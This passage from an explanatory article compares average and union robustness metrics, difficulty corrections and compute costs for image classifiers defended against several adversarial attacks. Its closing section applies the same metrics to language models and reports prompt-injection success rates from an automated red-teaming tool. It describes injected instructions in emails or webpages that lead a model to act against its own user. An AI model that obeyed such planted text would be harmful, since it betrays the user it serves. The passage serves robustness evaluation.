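| CIFAR-100 | 29.8% / 18.7% | 27.2% / 8.1% | 30.1% / 16.0% |

On ImageNette, MAX wins on both metrics whichever attack comes first. On CIFAR-100, it clearly beats the l2-first version on both. Against the l-infinity-first version, the averages are too close to rank the two, especially since the other MAX run scored 30.7%, but MAX still leads on union accuracy. Dai and colleagues suspect that defending against several attacks is very hard on CIFAR-100, where accuracies are at most about 32% under StAdv and 25% under l-infinity.

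The order of the attacks also matters on CIFAR-10. Starting with l-infinity attacks raises the sequential method's l-infinity accuracy from 36.4% to 42.2% and its union accuracy to 38.2%, slightly above MAX's. The clear reversal between these two methods therefore appears on only one of the three datasets, and only when training starts with l2 attacks.

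## What changes when the defender did not know some of the attacks?

Most of the models compared so far were trained on the attacks later used to test them, or on similar ones. A deployed model may face attacks invented after its training ended. Researchers then have to decide which attacks to include in the average or the union, as well as which of the two to report.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) describes the situation as a game. The set K contains every attack that can occur once the model is in use, and the defender's knowledge set contains the attacks that the defender can use to build the model. With full knowledge, the two sets are identical, as when researchers train a model with MAX or AVG and test it on the same attacks. With partial knowledge, the defender knows only some of the attacks in K. With no knowledge, K contains none of the attacks that the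 defender prepared for. For example, a defender might train against changes too small to see, while the attacker covers part of the picture with a conspicuous patch. Partial knowledge is the most realistic case for image classifiers, since attackers can keep using old attacks alongside new ones.

The knowledge set limits which attacks the defender can use for model selection as well as training. A defender who trains only on l2 attacks but keeps the checkpoint that does best against StAdv has still used StAdv.

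### Four scores instead of two

When the defender knows only some of the attacks, researchers can calculate both metrics twice, once over the known attacks and once over all the attacks in the suite. The defender can measure the scores on the known attacks before releasing the model, but only someone who also has the other attacks can measure the scores on the full suite.

The table shows the first stage of Dai and colleagues' sequential training, the final results of which appeared in the previous section. At this stage, the defender knows only l2 attacks. Both CIFAR-10 models went through adversarial training, one of them with an added penalty on how far attacks can move its output scores.

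| Training | l2 (known) | StAdv | l-infinity | ReColor | Average, all | Union, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 36.28% | 1.24% |
| With penalty | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 54.38% | 31.27% |

With a single known attack, the known average and the known union both equal the accuracy under that attack, which is about 70% for both models. A defender who saw only this result might prefer ordinary training, which has the higher clean accuracy (91.17% against 89.43%). Over all four attacks, the penalised model's average accuracy is 18 points higher and its union accuracy is 30 points higher.

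The drop in union accuracy from the known attacks to all attacks is the share of images that the model gets right under every known attack but wrong under at least one unseen attack. This share is 68.5% with ordinary training and 38.6% with the penalty.

The average over all attacks is harder to interpret because it mixes known and unseen attacks. With k known attacks and m unseen ones, the average over the unseen attacks alone is

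unseen average = [ (k + m) × average over all − k × average over known ] / m

Leaving the known attack out of the average gives 25.1% for ordinary training and 49.2% with the penalty, a gap of 24 points. Including it narrows the gap to 18 points because the models tie on that attack.

### Attacks that arrive one at a time

Dai and colleagues imagine a company that deploys a model, then learns of a new attack from a research paper or its own security team, and wants to update the model quickly. They call their sequential method continual robust training.

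They define success with two limits on the union loss over the known attacks. A looser limit applies during a grace period after each discovery, and a stricter one applies the rest of the time. An attack becomes known only when the defender discovers it, so an attack that only the attackers know about doesn't count towards either limit.

The next table follows one model through the whole sequence. Each update lasts ten epochs and samples one known attack per batch, as E-AT does. The penalty applies throughout.

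| Known attacks | Average, known | Union, known | Average, all | Union, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 69.84% | 69.84% | 54.38% | 31.27% |
| l2, StAdv | 62.16% | 55.83% | 50.75% | 15.29% |
| l2, StAdv, l-infinity | 55.38% | 35.68% | 59.57% | 35.52% |
| All four | 58.85% | 34.92% | 58.85% | 34.92% |

The known union halves over the sequence, even though the union over all four attacks ends slightly higher than it began. The known scores fall mainly because each new attack makes the test harder, so a defender can't use them to judge whether an update helped unless the list of attacks stays the same.

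The first update made the model worse on the full list of attacks. Training on StAdv raised StAdv accuracy from 48.2% to 65.1%, but accuracy under l-infinity attacks, which the defender didn't yet know about, fell from 34.0% to 15.4%. This drop halved the union accuracy over all attacks, and neither score on the known attacks could have shown it.

In the third row, the average over all attacks is higher than the average over the known ones. The only unseen attack left, ReColor, is an easy one, and the model's 72.2% accuracy under it raises the average.

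Dai and colleagues also tried other ways to update the model. The table compares them just after StAdv arrives.

| Update | Average, known | Union, known | Average, all | Union, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv only | 49.98% | 41.05% | 37.00% | 5.87% |
| MAX | 57.87% | 51.32% | 44.32% | 12.36% |
| Sampling | 56.07% | 48.13% | 44.40% | 13.80% |
| StAdv only, with penalty | 61.86% | 55.04% | 54.00% | 21.14% |
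| Sampling, with penalty | 62.16% | 55.83% | 50.75% | 15.29% |

Sampling with the penalty has the best scores on the known attacks, but its lead is less than a point, which is within the usual variation between training runs. Over all four attacks, its average accuracy is 3.3 points lower than that of the StAdv-only update with the penalty, and its union accuracy is 5.9 points lower. A defender choosing by scores on the known attacks would have picked the model that does worse against the attacks they did not know.

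That ranking changes, however, when the updates last 25 epochs instead of ten. Sampling with the penalty then comes out ahead over all four attacks, with an average of 54.6% and a union of 23.3%, against 53.0% and 20.5%. The benefit of using the penalty is much more consistent, with both penalised updates beating the three others in every column.

### Why would a penalty on l2 attacks help against StAdv?

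The penalty comes from a bound on how much a model's loss can differ between two attacks. For each image, let d₁ be the largest distance by which the first attack can move the model's output scores away from their values on the unaltered image, and d₂ the same for the second attack. Then, with high probability,

difference in loss ≤ M × mean of (d₁ + d₂) + D

where M is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the scores, and D is a statistical error that shrinks as the number of images grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the model can't do much worse under one than under the other. During training, the program adds λ times the mean of d₁ to the usual loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dai and colleagues call this adversarial l2 regularisation, or ALR. The "l2" refers to the distance between the scores, and the penalty works with any attack.

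The defender can calculate d₁ but not d₂, because d₂ belongs to the unseen attack, so reducing d₁ helps fully only if d₂ also falls. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) studied this link for an earlier penalty, variation regularisation, which uses the largest distance between the scores of any two altered versions of an image. By the triangle inequality, this distance is between d₁ and 2d₁, so the two penalties are closely related.

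Their argument needs an "expansion function" s, which increases steadily and approaches zero as its input does, such that

variation under known and unseen attacks together ≤ s(variation under the known attacks)

If such a function exists, reducing the variation under known attacks also lowers the limit on the variation under unseen ones. The 2022 paper proves that it exists for norm attacks when the model's features are a linear function of the image and satisfy a further technical condition. There is no such proof for neural networks, but there are measurements on 315 saved models for each of two known attacks, l-infinity and l2. In these, the larger variation always stayed below a straight line of fairly small slope. The argument fails if the defender knows no attacks, because the known variation is then zero for every model and gives no information about the rest.

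In CIFAR-10 tests, variation regularisation barely changed accuracy under the known attack. For a network trained on l-infinity attacks, that accuracy went from 47.5% to 48.8%. Union accuracy over a wider suite, which included larger budgets and StAdv, rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. For a network trained on l2 attacks, union accuracy rose from 0.3% to 11.8%, and clean accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. None of the four scores directly shows the drop in clean accuracy, so a results table needs a separate column for it.

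ALR's benefit also varies. On ImageNette with l2 attacks known, it raised union accuracy over four attacks from 3.2% to 18.0%. With l-infinity attacks known, ordinary training had the higher average accuracy over all four attacks (67.1% against 66.6%), but training with ALR had the higher union accuracy (52.9% against 50.3%). On CIFAR-100, Dai and colleagues found that ALR generally didn't improve on plain fine-tuning.

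### Twelve attacks, one of them known

In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the same group trained each model on one attack and tested it on twelve: l2, l-infinity, StAdv, ReColor and eight from an existing collection, including Snow, Elastic and Pixel. Besides ALR and variation regularisation, they tried two penalties that take less computation and need no attack. These compare the model's scores on an image with its scores on a copy with added noise, either Gaussian (drawn from a bell curve) or uniform (all values within a range are equally likely).

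| Known attack | Penalty | Clean | Known attack | Average, all | Union, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | None | 91.08% | 70.02% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| l2 | Variation | 89.99% | 70.38% | 48.94% | 5.40% |
| l2 | ALR | 89.57% | 70.29% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
| l2 | Uniform noise | 88.34% | 66.66% | 49.16% | 6.23% |
| l2 | Gaussian noise | 86.89% | 68.19% | 49.33% | 4.18% |
| l-infinity | None | 85.53% | 50.98% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
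| l-infinity | Variation | 82.58% | 51.53% | 50.50% | 5.08% |
| l-infinity | ALR | 83.18% | 51.47% | 50.02% | 5.52% |
| l-infinity | Uniform noise | 78.04% | 40.59% | 51.63% | 8.36% |
| l-infinity | Gaussian noise | 80.65% | 46.12% | 52.06% | 6.28% |

Gaussian noise gives the highest average and uniform noise the highest union, whichever attack the defender knows. Gaussian noise leads on the average by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, entirely because of the known attack. Over the eleven unseen attacks, the two tie at 47.6% when l2 is known and at 52.6% when l-infinity is known. Uniform noise leads on the union by about 2 points in both cases, which is a large difference at such low scores, but the experiment doesn't include repeated runs to show how much that difference varies.

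Uniform noise also has the lowest accuracy under the known attack in both halves of the table. When l-infinity is the known attack, its accuracy is 10 points below that of ordinary training. A defender who chose a penalty by accuracy under the known attack would therefore reject uniform noise, even though it produces the highest union accuracy over the twelve attacks.

When l-infinity is the known attack, the uniform-noise model leads on union accuracy because different attacks tend to break more of the same images. Pixel is the worst single attack for both noise penalties, leaving 26.6% accuracy with uniform noise and 26.0% with Gaussian noise. Union accuracy is 18 points lower than this with uniform noise and 20 points lower with Gaussian noise, because other attacks break many of the images that Pixel doesn't.

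Random noise worked only in the initial training. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNette models on a second attack, using uniform noise lowered union accuracy for many pairs of attacks, whereas ALR usually raised it.

### Correcting for difficulty

An accuracy of 26% under the Pixel attack might be a poor result or close to the best that anyone can achieve. To find out, researchers can compare the model with one that trained on that very attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) turned this comparison into a score called UAR, for unforeseen attack robustness:

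UAR = 100 × [ sum of acc(ε) ] / [ sum of acc*(ε) ]

Here acc(ε) is the model's accuracy under the attack at budget ε, acc*(ε) is the accuracy of a network trained against the attack at that budget, and both sums run over a range of budgets. According to OpenAI's post on the method, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a score near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence designed with prior knowledge of the attack.

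The range of budgets matters because too narrow a range can reverse the conclusions. OpenAI recommends starting from the largest range at which people can still recognise the images, then calibrating it against strong models. The post also describes a model trained against l-infinity attacks of increasing intensity. It first became more robust to both l-infinity and l1 attacks, but further training reduced its l1 robustness and left its l-infinity robustness about the same.

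The mean UAR, or mUAR, averages the scores for six attacks: l1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. The 2019 paper advises against training on these six, because mUAR would then no longer measure robustness to unforeseen attacks.

MultiRobustBench applies the same idea to each attack at each budget separately. Its competitiveness ratio comes in an average and a worst-case version:

average ratio = 100 × mean over attacks of [ acc(P) / acc*(P) ]

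worst-case ratio = 100 × minimum over attacks of [ acc(P) / acc*(P) ]

where P is an attack at a particular budget. The invented example below shows how the correction can change a ranking. The reference network for each attack trained on that attack.

| | Reference | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, mild attack | 90% | 81% | 63% |
| Accuracy, severe attack | 30% | 12% | 27% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 46.5% | 45.0% |
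| Ratio, mild attack | | 90 | 70 |
| Ratio, severe attack | | 40 | 90 |
| Average ratio | | 65 | 80 |
| Worst-case ratio | | 40 | 70 |

Model E has the higher average accuracy, but Model F has the higher average ratio because it comes close to the reference under the severe attack. Model F's worst-case ratio comes from the mild attack, even though its accuracy is much lower under the severe one.

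The average ratio and UAR can differ even for a single attack. Suppose a model and the reference both score 80% under a small budget, but under a large one the model scores 1% and the reference scores 10%. UAR adds the accuracies before dividing, so it is 100 × 81/90 = 90. The average ratio divides first and then averages the results, 100 and 10, to get 55. UAR therefore depends mostly on the budgets at which high accuracy is possible, while the average ratio weights all budgets equally.

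Correcting for difficulty is useful for judging a training method because it prevents one nearly unbeatable attack from making every defence look equally bad. Someone relying on the model still needs the uncorrected accuracy, because a ratio of 100 could mean that the model gets 10% of images right under an attack where nobody has done better.

The reference accuracies are estimates. Dai and colleagues obtained them by training small networks against each attack three times and averaging the results. A larger network could exceed them and score above 100.

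### Results for 16 models and 180 attacks

MultiRobustBench compared 16 published CIFAR-10 models under nine types of attack, each at 20 budgets, which makes 180 attacks. The types were l1, l2 and l-infinity noise, StAdv, ReColor, Elastic, two JPEG attacks and an attack limited by LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on a neural network's internal features. None of the models had trained on all nine types.

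The highest average ratio was 67.76, for a model trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks with additional data. The highest worst-case ratio was 3.30. Since no reference accuracy can exceed 100%, even the model with that worst-case ratio must have had an accuracy of 3.3% or less under at least one attack, compared with about 10% for random guessing on CIFAR-10.

The three models with the best worst-case ratios ranked fourth to sixth on the average ratio and had the lowest clean accuracies of the 16, at about 72%. Two trained on LPIPS attacks. The third trained without attacks, using only penalties based on random changes to the images. Their worst-case ratios were 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, so all 16 models fail almost completely under some attack.

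Dai and colleagues trained networks on LPIPS attacks for 200 epochs and tested a saved copy every five epochs. As training continued, the average ratio generally rose while the worst-case ratio fell. Elastic attacks, which distort the image by moving its pixels, caused the decline. Adding Elastic attacks to the training barely changed this pattern.

When they trained on l-infinity attacks instead, the worst-case ratio fell sharply within the first 50 epochs. An untrained network guesses, so its accuracy is about 10% under every attack. As it learns to recognise objects, it also starts to depend on features that an unfamiliar attack can change, so its accuracy under that attack can drop below 10%.

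Additional training data also raised the average ratio but usually not the worst-case ratio. A researcher who reported only the average would see both changes as clear improvements.

MultiRobustBench defines the worst case as the worst single attack at one budget, rather than the union of attacks. Applied to the twelve-attack experiment with l-infinity known, this measure could not show how much more the uniform-noise model's failures overlap across attacks. The benchmark's procedure could also produce a union score. It searches for the smallest budget that causes an error for each image and type of attack, and combining these results would show which images the model classifies correctly under every attack.

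### How unseen is an unseen attack?

The 2022 paper on variation regularisation calls an attack unforeseen only if its perturbation set contains everything in the defender's set and something more. An l2 attack with a budget of 0.51 would be unforeseen for a model trained at 0.50, although nobody would expect the two attacks to behave very differently. Most other researchers call an attack unseen if the model didn't train on it, even when the training covered most of the same changes.

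Researchers had described the LPIPS models as robust to unseen attacks because they resist l-infinity, l2, StAdv and ReColor attacks without training on any of them. Dai and colleagues point out that the LPIPS attack is stronger than all four and already includes a large part of the changes they make. MultiRobustBench lists these models as having seen 11.6% of attacks, which is the 20 LPIPS budgets plus the case of no attack. This percentage is based on the names of the attacks, so it doesn't account for the overlap between LPIPS and the other four.

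Other attacks are also related. Elastic is based on StAdv, and OpenAI found that tests with different norms give very similar information about robustness. In the sequential experiment, ReColor was still unseen after the third stage, but adding it lowered union accuracy only from 35.68% to 35.52%, so by then it hardly tested robustness to unknown attacks. Listing the training attacks beside the test attacks lets readers judge how similar they are.

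An attack that was left out of training is no longer unforeseen if the defender uses it to select a model. In the sequential experiments, Dai and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its performance on known attacks only. The strength of the penalty, λ, is harder to choose this way. They report two models trained on l2 attacks with ALR, the first with λ = 0.5 and the second with λ = 1. Both have about 70% accuracy under l2 attacks, but under StAdv the first has 17.4% and the second 48.2%. The models come from separate experiments, so λ may not explain the whole difference. Still, a defender who knew only l2 attacks would have had no reason to pick the second model, and one who picked it for its StAdv accuracy would have added StAdv to the knowledge set.

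A defender who knows several attacks can avoid this by leaving one out of training and using it to choose λ. The final test then needs attacks that were not used in either step. Public benchmarks make this difficult over time, since anyone developing a new defence can look up the attacks and see which settings do well against them.

### "All attacks" means all the attacks on the list

The columns for "all" attacks cover four attacks in one of these experiments and twelve in the other. With ordinary training on l2 attacks, average accuracy is 36.3% over the four and 44.3% over the twelve, while union accuracy is 1.2% over the four and 0.1% over the twelve. The numbers come from two separate training runs with nearly the same l2 accuracy. The average is higher over the twelve because several of the added attacks are mild. For example, the model has 80.3% accuracy under Glitch and 70.9% under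 Wood.

Longer lists of attacks can still leave out whole categories. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to new attacks, describes a collection of 18 attacks outside the usual norms, but notes that most research on unforeseen attacks covers only changes that people can't see. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can also make visible changes.

Adding attacks to the list can't raise the union accuracy, but it can raise or lower the average. The penalised model from the first table averages 54.4% over four attacks. A fifth attack could lower that to 43.5% if the model failed on every image, or raise it to 61.4% if the attack caused no errors beyond those the model already makes on unaltered images.

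## How is compute time reported, and what does the time column leave out?

Training against more attacks takes longer, so papers on multi-attack defences often print a time column beside the average and union accuracy. Ordinary training calculates one gradient per image in each epoch, to update the model. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack first calculates ten more to alter the image, so an epoch takes about eleven times as long. Running n attacks on every image, as AVG and MAX do, can multiply that time by up to n.

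Croce and Hein timed five methods on a single Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). They trained a small CIFAR-10 network against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks of ten steps each. The gradient counts below follow from that set-up and include the gradients that update the model.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Time relative to SAT | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 160 | 1.0 | 11 |
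| SAT | 161 | 1.0 | 11 |
| MSD | 306 | 1.9 | 11 |
| MAX | 466 | 2.9 | 31 |
| AVG | 479 | 3.0 | 33 |

SAT and E-AT run one attack per batch, so they take little longer than training against l-infinity alone, which took 151 seconds. MAX computes two fewer gradients than AVG because it updates the model on one altered image instead of three. MSD computes no more gradients than SAT, but it needs another forward pass (a run of the image through the network) for each of the three changes it tries at every step.

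The factor of n assumes that all attacks are equally expensive. If the attacks cost c₁ to cₙ per image, and a sampling method picks them with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

attack cost of AVG or MAX = c₁ + ... + cₙ

attack cost of sampling = p₁c₁ + ... + pₙcₙ

On ImageNet, Croce and Hein used 15 steps for l1 attacks and five for the other norms. An epoch took about 20 hours with l1 attacks and 6 hours with either of the others, so attacking every image in all three norms would take about 32 hours. E-AT took 13.5 hours, and SAT should take about 11, because it spends a third of its batches on the quick l2 attack, which E-AT skips. E-AT's lead of about 2 points in union accuracy on ImageNet probably took a quarter more time, although the two methods take the same time on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein left AVG, MAX and MSD out of the ImageNet comparison because of the compute they need, so it doesn't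 show whether they would have scored higher.

In the sequential experiment by Dai and colleagues, fine-tuning with MAX took longer as new attacks were added. Without the penalty, ten epochs took 4.00 hours with two known attacks, 5.62 with three and 8.45 with four. Sampling one attack per batch instead took 2.40, 2.27 and 2.34 hours.

### From one epoch to the total

Seconds per epoch leave out how many epochs a method needs. Croce and Hein trained the small network for 80 epochs from scratch but fine-tuned it for only three. At 160 seconds per epoch, E-AT took about 3.6 hours from scratch and eight minutes as fine-tuning, and the union accuracies were almost the same (42.4% and 42.2%).

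The eight minutes don't include the time spent adversarially training the starting model against l-infinity attacks. If that training also took 80 epochs, at 151 seconds each, it adds 3.4 hours and nearly all of the saving disappears. Fine-tuning takes little compute for someone who can download a robust network or already uses one.

Fine-tuning still takes less time than MAX when the starting model's training time is included. Fine-tuning with E-AT for 15 epochs reached 43.2% union accuracy in a total of about 4.0 hours, while training with MAX from scratch reached 44.0% in about 10.4 hours.

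An epoch isn't always the same amount of work either. When a model had originally trained on extra images, Croce and Hein filled half of each batch with them but still counted an epoch as one pass through the standard training set, so each epoch had twice as many batches. For their largest network, an epoch took over 10,000 seconds with the extra images, compared with about 6,100 without them.

Time columns usually leave out the runs that researchers discard. For fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein tried two initial learning rates and kept the better one, so anyone who has to repeat the search needs twice the time. Results can also vary between random seeds. On MNIST, E-AT had a mean union accuracy of 50.6%, but its best run reached 54.4%. The time for a single run is therefore the time needed for a typical result, while getting the best of several runs takes the combined time of all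 of them.

Choosing a checkpoint also takes time, which a time column may or may not include. Dai and colleagues tested their models after every epoch against the attacks used in training. Testing on 10,000 images with the same attacks would add almost a fifth to the time for an epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

### Hours for a sequence of updates

For CIFAR-10 models trained on l2, StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor attacks, Dai and colleagues report 13.15 hours for random sampling, 26.86 for the sequential method, 51.55 for AVG and 61.09 for MAX. Their main table lists the sequential method's hours stage by stage, and these have to be added up:

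17.17 + 3.47 + 2.87 + 3.35 = 26.86

The last row of that table lists 3.35 hours for the finished model, which is only an eighth of its total compute time. Initial training on l2 attacks takes almost two thirds of the total. The penalty on output scores accounts for a large part of that stage's time, since the same stage took 8.68 hours without it.

The hours for training from scratch use a different rule. Dai and colleagues trained these models for 100 epochs, kept the best checkpoint, from epoch E*, and reported

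hours = (E* / 100) × hours for all 100 epochs

The reported time for fine-tuning covers all ten epochs, wherever the best checkpoint was. The time for training from scratch deliberately stops at the best epoch. This favours training from scratch, because in practice a developer recognises the best epoch only after running later ones. If MAX had peaked at epoch 60, for example, the full run would have taken about 102 hours.

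Scaled hours can also fall when an attack is added. In a longer table in the same paper, MAX took 79.04 hours on three attacks and 55.54 on four. An extra attack can't shorten an epoch, so the three-attack model may have peaked much later, or trained on a slower or busier machine.

The longer table also gives different hours for models with identical scores. AVG took 50.54 hours there, MAX 55.54 and random sampling 12.41. The first stage of the sequential method took 11.15 hours instead of 17.17, which lowers the method's total by 22%, to 20.84 hours. The order of the four methods by time stays the same.

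Random sampling takes the least time only if the defender knows all four attacks at the start. A company that learns of them one at a time would have to train a new model after each discovery. According to Dai and colleagues, this would take 44 hours in total, compared with roughly 17 for fine-tuning without the penalty. If the company mainly wants to know how long its deployed model stays exposed to a new attack, the relevant figure is the time for the latest update, which is 3.35 hours for the sequential method and 13.15 for random sampling.

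### Seconds or operations?

Wall-clock time depends on the machine and on what else is running on it. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of network for ten epochs on ReColor attacks alone in two sequences of attacks, at a different point in each. This took 3.11 hours in one sequence and 4.35 in the other. A difference of a few per cent between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is faster.

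Comparing times between papers is even less reliable. Dai and colleagues trained on l-infinity attacks for ten epochs in 1.57 hours, or 565 seconds per epoch. Croce and Hein needed 922 seconds per epoch with the same network architecture, dataset, norm and number of attack steps. The attack code and training loss differed, and the hardware probably did too, but the times don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

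Counting gradient steps makes the comparison independent of hardware. It works well for AVG and MAX in the table at the start of this section, where the counts relative to SAT (3.0 and 2.8) are close to the measured times. It fails for MSD because it leaves out the additional forward passes.

FLOPs, the number of additions and multiplications on decimal numbers, include forward passes and also reflect the size of the network. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass, which calculates the gradient, needs twice as many operations as a forward pass. An ordinary attack step then costs 3 units and an MSD step, with three forward passes and one backward pass, costs 5. Adding 3 units for the model update gives

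MSD relative to SAT = (10 × 5 + 3) / (10 × 3 + 3) ≈ 1.6

Croce and Hein measured 1.9 on the small network and 1.7 on a larger one. Operation counts leave out delays such as moving data or waiting for the next batch, which someone renting the GPU still pays for. Reporting both operation counts and hours on a named GPU is useful, because counts make methods comparable across papers and hours help with planning.

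### Which methods are worth their cost?

A method is on the frontier of score and compute time if no other method scores at least as high in the same time or less. The methods on the frontier can change depending on which score is used, as they do for the four methods from Dai and colleagues.

| Method | Hours | Average | On frontier? | Union | On frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 13.15 | 54.27% | yes | 30.76% | yes |
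| Sequential | 26.86 | 58.85% | yes | 34.92% | yes |
| AVG | 51.55 | 54.50% | no | 30.39% | no |
| MAX | 61.09 | 54.18% | no | 37.44% | yes |

The sequential method takes 13.7 hours longer than random sampling and raises both average and union accuracy by over 4 points, at about 3 hours per point. MAX takes 34.2 hours longer than the sequential method. It adds 2.5 points of union accuracy, at nearly 14 hours per point, but lowers average accuracy by 4.7 points. A developer who reports only the average has no reason to train with MAX, but one who needs the highest union accuracy of the four methods has to use it. Neither would choose AVG, which takes four times as long as random sampling and has slightly lower union accuracy.

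Croce and Hein's results for training from scratch follow a similar pattern. On average accuracy, E-AT is the only method on the frontier, since it is the fastest and ties with SAT for the highest score. On union accuracy, MSD and MAX are also on the frontier, but MAX takes 52% longer than MSD and scores 0.1 points higher, a difference far smaller than the variation between seeds.

Adding another method can also change the frontier. Dai and colleagues tried a version of the sequential method that applies the penalty to the network's internal features instead of its output scores. In the longer table, it reached an average accuracy of 59.38% and a union accuracy of 37.15% in 19.96 hours. MAX took 55.54 hours, about 36 hours more, and its union accuracy was only 0.3 points higher, which is within the noise. With this version included, there is hardly any reason to choose MAX on CIFAR-10 under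 either metric.

On ImageNette, however, MAX is worth considering under both metrics. It took 14.60 hours, compared with under four for the sequential method with the penalty on output scores, but scored 4.8 points higher on average accuracy and 12.7 points higher on union accuracy. All four methods are on both frontiers there, because each slower method scores higher on both metrics.

### Testing costs less for the union than for the average

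Each model is trained once, but evaluating it also takes compute time. Union accuracy can be faster to measure than average accuracy because the program can skip the remaining attacks on an image once one has broken it, whereas the average requires the result of every attack.

Take the E-AT model that Croce and Hein fine-tuned from an l-infinity-trained network, and suppose the test set has 10,000 images. With a clean accuracy of 82.7%, the model gets 1,730 images wrong without any attack, and neither metric requires attacking those. The l-infinity attack then has to run on the other 8,270 images and leaves 4,430 correct. The l1 and l2 attacks need to run on at most those 4,430 images each:

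union: 8,270 + 4,430 + 4,430 = 17,130 runs at most

average: 3 × 8,270 = 24,810 runs

The union therefore takes at least 31% fewer runs. The order of the attacks matters, because running l2 first, which leaves 6,810 images correct, and then l1 would raise the limit to 19,950. If the attacks take different amounts of time, the best one to start with breaks many images per second and isn't necessarily the strongest.

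The saving is larger for weak models and long lists of attacks. In the twelve-attack experiment by Dai and colleagues, the model trained on l2 attacks without a penalty had 91.08% clean accuracy but 0.79% accuracy under StAdv. On 10,000 images, an evaluator who ran StAdv first would need at most 9,977 attack runs to compute union accuracy, compared with 109,296 to compute average accuracy.

With these shortcuts, only the first attack gets a complete column of results, so readers can't see the accuracy under the others or how the result changes when one attack is left out. An evaluator who wants separate columns has to do all the runs, and the union accuracy then needs no further runs. The average also allows some early stopping within each attack. If PGD breaks an image on its first restart, the program can skip the remaining restarts for that image without changing PGD's column.

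### What MultiRobustBench could afford

Testing MultiRobustBench's 16 models under 180 attacks takes 2,880 evaluations. Dai and colleagues saved time by using a binary search to find the smallest budget at which each type of attack succeeds. The search starts near the middle of the 20 budgets and moves to smaller ones if the attack succeeds or larger ones if it fails. It needs at most five runs per type, so the nine types take at most 45 runs per image instead of 180. This assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget would also succeed at every larger one. Unlike skipping broken images, the search fills in the results for all 180 attacks, so it also reduces the time needed to compute average accuracy.

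The group still had to limit compute, so they used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for the l1, l2 and l-infinity tests, because they tested every model on 60 combinations of norm and budget. The benchmark covers only CIFAR-10, since large networks and datasets such as ImageNet would have needed too much compute. For their experiments on network size, extra data and training length, they used even faster attacks in the three norms, and they warn that those scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard.

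Correcting for difficulty also took a lot of compute, because it required three small reference networks for each of the 180 attacks, or 540 in total. Most of these attacks had 20 steps. At the speed Croce and Hein measured on a similar network, 100 epochs of training with 20-step attacks would take about 8 hours, so all 540 networks would take about 4,300 hours, or half a year on one GPU. This estimate is rough, but it explains the choice of small networks. A defence's time column wouldn't include this time, because it doesn't belong to any single defence.

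### Unequal effort

When time is short, researchers run some attacks more thoroughly than others. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, Dai and colleagues used the full AutoAttack for l2 and l-infinity but a single 20-step attack each for StAdv and ReColor. In the test with eight dissimilar attacks, Croce and Hein gave the patch and border attacks ten restarts of 100 steps and the fog and snow attacks 100 steps in total. The border attack was the most damaging of the eight, which may partly be because it had ten times as many steps as the fog and snow attacks.

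Running an attack too briefly can make both metrics too high, but by different amounts. If one of four attacks misses adversarial examples on 6% of the images, the average accuracy is 1.5 points too high. The union accuracy may still be correct if the other attacks break all of those images, but it is 6 points too high if they break none. The union is therefore inflated more than the average when the other attacks break few of the images that the weak attack misses.

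The bias can change a ranking if the attack misses more images on one model than on another. It can also mislead a developer about what to fix, because the attack given the most computing time tends to look like the model's main weakness.

Giving every attack the same number of steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because some searches are harder. Croce and Hein used three times as many steps for l1 as for l-infinity in their ImageNet training, and ten times as many on MNIST. An evaluator can instead increase the steps and restarts of each attack until the model's accuracy stops falling, and report how many of each that took. Even then, the attack may be stuck, as PGD was on the MNIST models with masked gradients, in which case more computing time won't help.

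## How does the same choice appear in tests of language models?

Developers test language models mainly against two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt written to obtain harmful help that the model would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads during a task, such as an email or a webpage, and a model that follows it acts against its own user. The usual score is the attack success rate, which can mean either of two things:

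attempt-level rate = mean over targets of [ mean over attempts of success(target, attempt) ]

scenario-level rate = mean over targets of [ max over attempts of success(target, attempt) ]

A target is a harmful request or a scenario (a task in which an attacker can plant text), and success is 1 if the attempt works and 0 if it fails. Subtracting the two rates from 100% gives the average accuracy and the union accuracy, with targets in place of images and attempts in place of attacks. The attempts can be different attacks or one attack repeated. Repeating an attack can change the result because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time.

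### Two success rates from one test

Developers publish most of these results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives both rates for prompt injection in coding tasks. Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. It had already trained on the same scenarios against earlier models. The table shows results for models that reason at length before answering, with and without probes that check incoming material for hidden instructions.

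| Model | Attempts | Scenarios | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

Without probes, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, or one in 178. The successes were spread over 13 scenarios, so an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded at least once in about a third of all scenarios.

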